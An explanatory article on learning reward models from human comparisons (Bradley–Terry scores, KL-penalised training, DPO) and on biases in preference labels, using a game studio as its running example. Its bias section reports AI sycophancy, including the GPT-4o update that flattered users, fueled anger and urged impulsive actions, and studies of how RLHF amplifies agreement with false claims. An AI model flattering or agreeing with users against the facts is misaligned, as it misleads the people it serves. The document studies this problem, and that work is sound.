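Suppose players compare three levels, A, B and C, with 20 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 12 times, and A beats C 16 times. The Bradley–Terry model gives each level a score, r, and assumes that the chance of one level beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

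P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, each level has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring level's chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. That gives log(15/5) = 1.10 between A and B, log(12/8) = 0.41 between B and C, and log(16/4) = 1.39 between A and C. But the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to about 1.5, not 1.39, so no three scores can match all the results exactly. The team needs a measure of how badly a set of scores fits, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

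loss = −(sum of log P(choice) over all the choices players made)

The less likely a choice is according to the scores, the more it adds to the loss. If the scores give A a 74% chance of being chosen over B, each choice of A adds 0.30 and each choice of B adds 1.35. A program adjusts the scores until no small change reduces the loss. With C's score fixed at 0, it arrives at about 1.43 for A and 0.37 for B.

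| Pair | Players' choices | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A won 75% | A wins 74% |
| B against C | B won 60% | B wins 59% |
| A against C | A won 80% | A wins 81% |

Anyone can check this answer by hand, because at the best fit each level's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Level A won 31 of its 40 comparisons, and the scores predict 20 × 0.743 + 20 × 0.807 = 31 wins.

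The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 101.43, 100.37 and 100 would give the same predictions, so A's score of 1.43 doesn't show that A is fun. For chatbots, adding a different constant to the scores for each request wouldn't change any prediction, so the scores can't show whether a poem is better than a recipe written for a different request. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. For example, doubling them would raise A's predicted chance of beating C from 81% to 95%.

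Twenty comparisons are also too few to tell similar levels apart. B won 12 of 20 against C, but 20 flips of a fair coin give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time.

### Scoring levels nobody has played

To score new levels, the team replaces the list of scores with a neural network called the reward model. It takes in a level, for example as a grid of tiles, and outputs one number. The loss stays the same. For each comparison, the network scores both levels, and the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, rather than the scores themselves, to make the player's choice more likely. Since the same weights score every level, each comparison also affects the scores of other levels. If players keep choosing levels with a row of enemies to knock over, the network will probably give a high score to a new level that has one.

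For chatbots, developers often build the reward model from a trained language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model can draw on what the language model has learned about text, so it only has to learn people's preferences from the labels.

However good the network is, it can't predict every choice if players choose inconsistently. In the example, the best guess for each pair is the level that players chose more often. These guesses are right for 43 of the 60 choices, or 72%, and no set of scores can do better.

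The team can estimate this limit from how often two players agree. If each player matches the general opinion with probability a, two players agree when both match it or both miss it:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which makes *a*, the chance that a rater's label matches the general opinion, about 84%. Even a reward model that always predicted the general opinion would match a single rater's labels only about 84% of the time. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses a version of this calculation for three possible answers to compare its model's accuracy with the highest that human labels allow. The calculation treats every disagreement as a random error. If players disagree because their tastes differ, a reward model that took into account who was answering could do better.

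*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) measured the limit for graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. They agreed moderately more than chance, about as much as people agree about food or films. Typography produced roughly twice as strong a signal as color harmony. A small network trained on the designers' choices predicted 61% of comparisons correctly, against a ceiling of 74% that the researchers calculated for a single designer. None of the nine existing models they tested exceeded 55%. Part of the network's error came from disagreement among the designers, so better training could reduce only the rest.

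Reward models for creative writing have produced mixed results. In *LitBench* (2025), a Bradley–Terry model trained on Reddit users' story preferences matched people's choices 78% of the time, but people disagreed with it about 40% of the time on newly generated stories. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Models that output only a score fell to 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing, while models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. Both kinds varied widely between genres. High accuracy on a general test may therefore come from spotting mistakes, so the studio team should test its reward model on pairs of levels that both work properly.

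Ambiguous labels also make the learned scores less reliable. In simulations with a known reward, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons led to worse and more variable results, and suggested that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. Filtering makes sense when the ambiguity comes from careless raters. But if players split evenly because two levels are equally enjoyable, the split is accurate information, and a model trained without such pairs would tend to exaggerate the gaps between levels.

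### Corrections for real raters

Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each clip. If B beats C eight times, loses four times and ties eight times, the scores are the same as if B had won 12 times and lost eight. The scores therefore don't show whether players find two levels equally good or disagree about which is better.

They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

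P(choice) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

People sometimes press the wrong key when one clip is obviously better, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap is large. With a gap of 5, one wrong answer adds 5.0 to the loss under the plain formula and 2.9 with the correction, so a mistake distorts the scores less. The correction also widens the estimated gaps. A won 16 of its 20 comparisons with C, or 80%. If a tenth of the answers are random, attentive players probably chose A about 83% of the time, and the gap grows from 1.39 to 1.61. The 10% is an assumption, but the studio team could estimate its own figure by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

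Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, called an ensemble. Each trained on its own random sample of the labels, in which some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. The software put the models' scores on a common scale and averaged them, which evens out some of each model's errors.

The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show raters. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and it sometimes did worse than choosing at random. The models may disagree about a pair because the clips are confusing or almost equally good, and then the rater's answer teaches them little. Ideally, the software would choose the pairs whose answers would improve the reward most, but that is harder to calculate. The studio team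 could try choosing pairs by disagreement and at random, and check which gives better predictions.

Raters first compared clips from an untrained policy so that training could start with a reasonable reward. They then labelled clips less and less often as training went on.

To detect memorised labels, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data from each model and measured the model's loss on that data. They adjusted the penalty on large weights until this loss was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. The studio team should hold back whole levels rather than individual comparisons, because a model trained on a level's other comparisons has already learned something about that level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also recommends checking whether choices that the model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and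 how a policy trained on the scores behaves.

Some reward models also learn from raters' reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot driving around obstacles. Raters chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network has one output for the reward and another that predicts the reasons, and training adds the error on the reasons, multiplied by 0.2, to the usual loss. Both outputs share the network's earlier layers, so these layers have to represent things like clearance, which the raters' choices alone don't identify. Adding the learned reward to the robot's ordinary task reward raised its success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but the comparison was only with the task reward alone, so it doesn't show how much the reasons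 contributed. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra information that a program can compute, such as the length and toxicity of a response. Their best score rose from below 0.74 to 0.84 (guessing gives 0.5), but these features don't show why a rater chose a response.

### One scale and equal noise

The Bradley–Terry model places every level on a single scale, but preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 15 of 20 comparisons. Every level then has 20 wins and 20 losses, so the model gives them all the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although players favored one level in each. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for cycles before training. They found none in any individual designer's choices, but the designers kept comparing until they settled on a ranking, which may have discouraged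 contradictions. A group's majority choices can form a cycle even when each member is consistent.

Even without cycles, the scores may not measure a real quantity. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if people only compare outputs, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the order of their preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to get the order right, and proposes an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. The order is enough if the team only wants to pick the best of several finished levels. But the usual training objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because they determine how often the generator makes each level.

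The standard method also assumes that chance affects everyone's choices equally. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. Each rater has their own preferences but the same amount of noise, and a single reward has to fit all their labels. Suppose two players enjoy A more than C by the same amount, but one pays attention and chooses A 95% of the time, while the other is watching television and chooses it 60% of the time. The attentive player's labels give a reward gap of 2.94, but the pooled labels give only 1.24, because the method treats the second player's inattention as a weaker preference. The team could show each player some pairs twice to measure consistency, although this would not help with groups whose tastes conflict.

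### What a clip is worth

When raters judge clips, Christiano and colleagues assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its moments. A brilliant moment therefore counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end, and whatever happens after the clip doesn't count.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car scrapes the wall but narrowly escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the scrape has been penalized so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

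Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge how far behavior falls short of the best possible, which they call regret. If nothing depends on chance:

regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a position is the total reward a perfect player could still collect from there. Suppose a van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination, which is six steps away. After two steps in the right direction, it has lost two points and has four steps to go, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, it has lost two points and has eight steps to go, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. Using regret in the Bradley–Terry formula instead gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

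To test this, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game with known costs and payoffs, and had each of them judge 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. With small sets of labels, rewards learned from regret also led to near-perfect driving more often. With large sets, both methods worked well, but the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-rewards method. Without those pairs, that method did worse than random driving.

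Another weakness of summed rewards is that adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length but can change the best strategy. If the van gains a point per step instead of losing one, it earns the most by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues made all episodes the same length to stop the end of an episode from revealing the goal, and this also avoids the problem with constants.

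The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good play, and the software has to estimate the value of perfect play. This estimate is feasible in a small delivery game whose rewards everyone knows, but it is unclear what perfect play would mean if the reward is fun.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the software interprets their labels as comparisons of total reward. The software learns how each action compares with the best available one and uses that comparison as the reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which raters consider how the current policy is likely to continue, so they don't need to know the best possible play.

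*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to change how raters choose instead. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward, or teaching them to calculate it, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. Changing only the question helped in some settings. When people learned a method in one game and then judged clips from another, only summing rewards carried over, perhaps because calculating regret was more tiring. A better fit didn't guarantee a better reward, since labels from people trained to add up rewards led to comparatively poor learned rewards. The studio team's instructions to raters have to match its formula, or the reward will be calculated from a wrong assumption about how the raters chose.

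Most chatbot training avoids this problem because raters judge a whole response and the reward model gives it a single score. The studio team can do the same by scoring each level as a whole.

### From scores to a trained policy

If the generator simply maximised the reward in the example, it would make nothing but A. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which for a chatbot is a language model that can already follow instructions. Training then maximises:

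average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed. It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new policy's outputs, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly change is penalized, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it trained on, and the policy's outputs should stay varied.

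This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the results for the three levels with two generators, one that starts by making them equally often and one that rarely makes A.

| Starting chances of A, B and C | β | Chances after training |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 63%, 22%, 15% |
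| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.25 | 98%, 1.4%, 0.3% |
| 1%, 9%, 90% | 1 | 4%, 12%, 84% |
| 1%, 9%, 90% | 0.25 | 70%, 9%, 21% |

With equal starting chances and β = 1, always making A would give a reward of 1.43 and a penalty of 1.10, for a net of 0.33. Leaving the generator unchanged would give a reward of 0.60 and no penalty. The mixture in the first row gives a reward of 0.98 and a penalty of 0.19, for a net of 0.79, the highest net of any mixture.

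The starting chances matter as much as the scores. With β = 1, a generator that rarely makes level A still rarely makes it after training, even though players like it best. If the starting generator can never make a level, training won't change that, whatever the level's score. With a small β, training strongly favors the top-scoring level, which can greatly reduce the variety of levels the generator makes.

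Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Careless players' labels shrink the gaps between scores, which weakens the training, so the team may have to choose a new β whenever it changes its raters. Adding a constant to every score has no effect here, because Z cancels it.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory and to statistical physics, where it is known as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. It notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered the formula. They usually can't apply it directly, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible output. Instead, a learning algorithm samples outputs, subtracts the penalty from each one's reward and gradually adjusts the policy.

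### Skipping the reward model

The solution can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap between two scores from the generator's probabilities. In the first row of the table, the trained generator makes A 2.9 times as often as B, and log(2.9) is 1.06, which is the gap between their scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this to avoid needing a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β × log(new probability / starting probability). Z cancels because it is the same for both outputs. The loss now depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so a program can train the policy directly on the labels. Training makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

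In the original experiments, with language models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single requests. It is also simpler and needs less memory. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF also scores new outputs that the policy produces during training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, warns that DPO can do much worse when the policy's outputs differ from the labelled ones. In an experiment for *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a DPO model kept getting better at predicting unseen human choices, but its own responses improved at first and then got worse. The RLHF model's responses improved throughout the run. When both models had changed only slightly, and by the same amount, from the starting model, DPO gave better responses.

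DPO also measures progress relative to the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favors the worse output. In the third row of the table, players prefer A, but training that reduces C from 90 times as common as A to about 22 times as common still counts as progress. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the starting model is good enough, and adds a constraint that pushes the policy to favor the preferred output. But the table shows the solution to the RLHF objective, so RLHF has the same problem with a poor starting model. For the studio team, a better starting generator or a smaller β would help with either method.

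The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DPO as far simpler than methods based on reinforcement learning but says those methods still perform better. Oprea and Bâra note that a separate reward model also has other uses. The studio team could use it to discard weak levels before players see them, and test it for mistakes before training a generator on its scores.

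## Finding and reducing bias in the labels

The calculations so far treat raters' mistakes as random, so enough labels should average them out. A bias is an error in the same direction each time. If players tend to pick whichever level they played last, collecting ten times as many labels will make the results more precise but won't remove the effect of that habit.

A tendency in the labels may reflect a real preference rather than a bias. Players who pick long levels may enjoy having more to do, in which case the generator should make long levels. To tell a preference from a bias, the studio team has to change one feature of a level and leave the rest alone.

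### Length and polish

Long, well-formatted answers are often better because they contain more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a public dataset used to train reward models. When only one of two chatbot responses used formatting such as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures don't show whether people liked the formatting and jargon or the content that came with them.

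The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the results to remove it. The model had rewritten both versions, so they differed mainly in that feature. The team made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), and three people judged each pair.

On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. The correlation was +0.36 for a reward model trained on the public data. Across the features, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose differently from the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they did so more than half the time. They matched people's choices most closely on structure, which people also liked. A reward model can therefore turn a weak pattern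 in the labels into a strong preference that the raters don't share.

Raters may also miss parts of a long answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study that tracked raters' reading, found that raters read only about 55% of a response on average and often decided before reaching the end. They skipped about 22 words in responses they rejected and 16 in those they chose, mostly near the end. Padding or a mistake in the last paragraph may have little effect on the label.

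To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data and labelled the exaggerated version as worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general benchmark. Correcting for one feature at a time may miss the effects of combinations. Oprea and Bâra found that features such as length had weak effects individually, but their interactions influenced what reward models learned.

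The studio team can make similar pairs by adding a flat, empty stretch to a level or giving it a prettier background. If players prefer the longer version, length is influencing their answers even when it gives them nothing more to do.

### Agreement and flattery

Chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong or praise weak work, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A formula based on these features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

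Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to select responses, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

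A small preference for agreement among raters can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn 0.5 less, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty on changing the policy. With β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 29%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 65%.

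A chatbot that initially agrees 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time, even with the smaller β. Real rewards vary from answer to answer. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

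Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false claims. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. It doesn't remove sycophancy already present before training, and the software has to identify which claims are false.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and then score how far each response supported it. The model's verdicts on whether responses agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The team applied the model to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

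| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. All three groups of raters leaned towards agreement when users made valid factual claims, as they should, but the groups differed when users made invalid moral claims. For those claims, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points.

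Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its labels explains part of this. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote for whichever response they prefer, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers pretended to be the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study their values. The datasets also contain different claims and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative raters and giving more weight to examples in which the user is wrong. If users are right in most of the data, a reward model may learn that agreement is always good.

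How much people like flattery seems to depend on how strong it is. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than answers from a non-sycophantic model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

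In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when responses became sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports average satisfaction of 4.41 with an ordinary assistant and 3.76 with a deliberately objective one. Two sycophantic versions also scored below the ordinary assistant. Raters may penalise bluntness more than they reward flattery. Asking raters separately whether an answer was correct and whether it was pleasant would prevent them from overlooking a mistake because of a kind tone.

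### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

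OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

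Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they were likely to share the bias of the new reward signal.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, which it later called "the wrong call".

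The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said problems with a model's behavior could now block a release even if the metrics looked good, and hands-on testing would count for more. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

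OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause. If the studio team trains its generator on replays, it should use a different measure to decide whether the new levels are better.

### Familiarity

People tend to like things they have seen before and can understand easily. This bias does little harm when they judge instructions for changing a tire, but it matters more for jokes, which usually need some surprise. If raters favor familiar jokes over equally funny new ones, training will make the policy repeat old jokes.

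Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. To measure how typical a text is, they used the probability that a language model assigns to it before any training on human preferences. They then took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct and fitted this formula to the raters' scores for overall helpfulness:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text)

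If typicality made no difference, α would be 0. It was 0.57 using one language model and 0.65 using another. But the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. The pairs of answers also came from a general dataset rather than one of jokes or stories.

Adding this term to the reward changes the solution of the training objective:

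new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose a chatbot knows three jokes and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Because the jokes are equally funny, training wouldn't change these chances without typicality bias. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the chances become 66%, 24% and 11%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the exponent to 6, and the chatbot then tells the first joke 95% of the time.

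More labels from the same kind of raters won't fix this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the bias persists as preference data grows. But labels aren't the only cause of repetitive writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, so changing only the raters would not have removed it.

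Zhang and colleagues get more variety from a model that has already been trained by asking it for several responses and the probability of each. For example, they ask for five jokes about coffee instead of one. For creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, but it doesn't correct the labels. To look for bias in its own labels, the studio team could ask players which level surprised them more as well as which was more fun. The team could then check whether the reward model undervalues surprising levels that players enjoyed.

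### Presentation order

A player comparing two levels may remember the second better or be tired by the time they reach it. To measure the effect, the team can add an order term, c, to the Bradley–Terry formula. If players try A first:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + c)))

If players try A second, we subtract c from the gap between the two levels' scores instead. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons when players try it first and 50% when they try it second. The gap and c are then both 0.42, so going first helps A as much as its higher quality does.

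If half the players try each order, A wins 60% overall, and ignoring order gives an estimated gap of 0.41, which is almost correct. But if every player tries A first, the estimated gap is 0.85, twice the true one. Randomising the order therefore removes most of this error, even if the team never estimates c.

Trying an option first may have little or no effect on whether people choose it. In a study of 500 people who tried three chatbots, participants chose the one they had tried first no more often than expected by chance. It is unknown whether the same is true of game levels, so the team should test it.

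The answer options can also cause bias. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) notes that people in surveys and labelling tasks often avoid answers that create extra work. If players have to explain themselves whenever they answer "neither", they may choose a level they didn't like just to skip the explanation.

### Changes during a session

Raters may judge differently after an hour than they did at the start. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could make raters prefer answers that comfort and validate. It contains a hypothesis, a method for testing it and some illustrative calculations, but no data on raters.

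In one calculation, raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and the strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, the chance rises by 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, the resulting reward gap is 0.12, and training with β = 0.1 would make that kind of answer about 3.3 times as likely relative to the alternative. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the shift.

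If the hypothesis is right, a rater's choices should drift during a session, especially after distressing material. Several raters' choices might also shift together when their working conditions change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study to test their measures of emotional style on the outputs of public models, but it couldn't show that raters' stress had caused any differences.

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in judging creative work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), four of the seven people who judged stories reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their judgments and two said "maybe". The group worked at a steady pace, but raters can become less careful without slowing down.

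Repetition can also change a rater's reactions. People often like something more after seeing it a few times, but with enough repetition the effect can reverse. One annotator for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, noticed their reactions changing after labelling many examples. The researchers plan to start new annotators with short sessions to collect some judgments before heavy exposure. The studio team should also keep sessions short, and mix the levels so that no generator's levels always come last.

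### Whether a label expresses a preference

All of these corrections assume the rater already had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly random answers. People may answer a question because someone asked it, even if they have no opinion.

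Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM in which the same person scored the same chatbot response more than once, on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of response | Example | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
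| Measurement artifact: the task failed | A response that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A response agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Of 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical response differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based this on the content and the scores, without asking the raters. Someone might score a greeting 50 one day because the other chatbots' greetings were better, and 100 another day because they were worse. The difference would then reflect a real preference about how the greeting compared with the others.

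To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often the same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%), a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Both figures probably overstate inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical responses. The PluriHarms ratings covered only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of them.

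The three remaining PluriHarms pairs provide better evidence because each contains the same request in two wordings. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A reward model trained on such ratings may learn to respond to the wording rather than the danger.

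### Removing inconsistent raters

The raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms was not random, which makes it more serious. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Keeping only the consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that much, although they describe the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes. They also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

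Their measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who gives every privacy request a 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

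One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that changeable answers still contain information. A player who picks level A over level B in three sessions out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct on the spot, but they worry that the model also treats answers from people with no preference, or answers that depend on the wording, as weak preferences. That is a good reason to test for these problems, but it doesn't show that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, which the researchers say is still an open question.

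Filtering raters by consistency can also remove a point of view. In this study, age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering would not have removed a particular demographic group, but it would have removed many of the more permissive raters. In other tasks it could well remove a group, such as people working in their second language. In the studio's case, it would probably remove beginners. A beginner may clear a level easily one day and get stuck on the first jump the next, and so give two honest but different answers.

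### An audit for the studio team

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats before judging that person's consistency. Players who can compare only 15 pairs of levels in an hour won't reach those numbers, but the studio team can still pool repeats from many players to check the question and the procedure.

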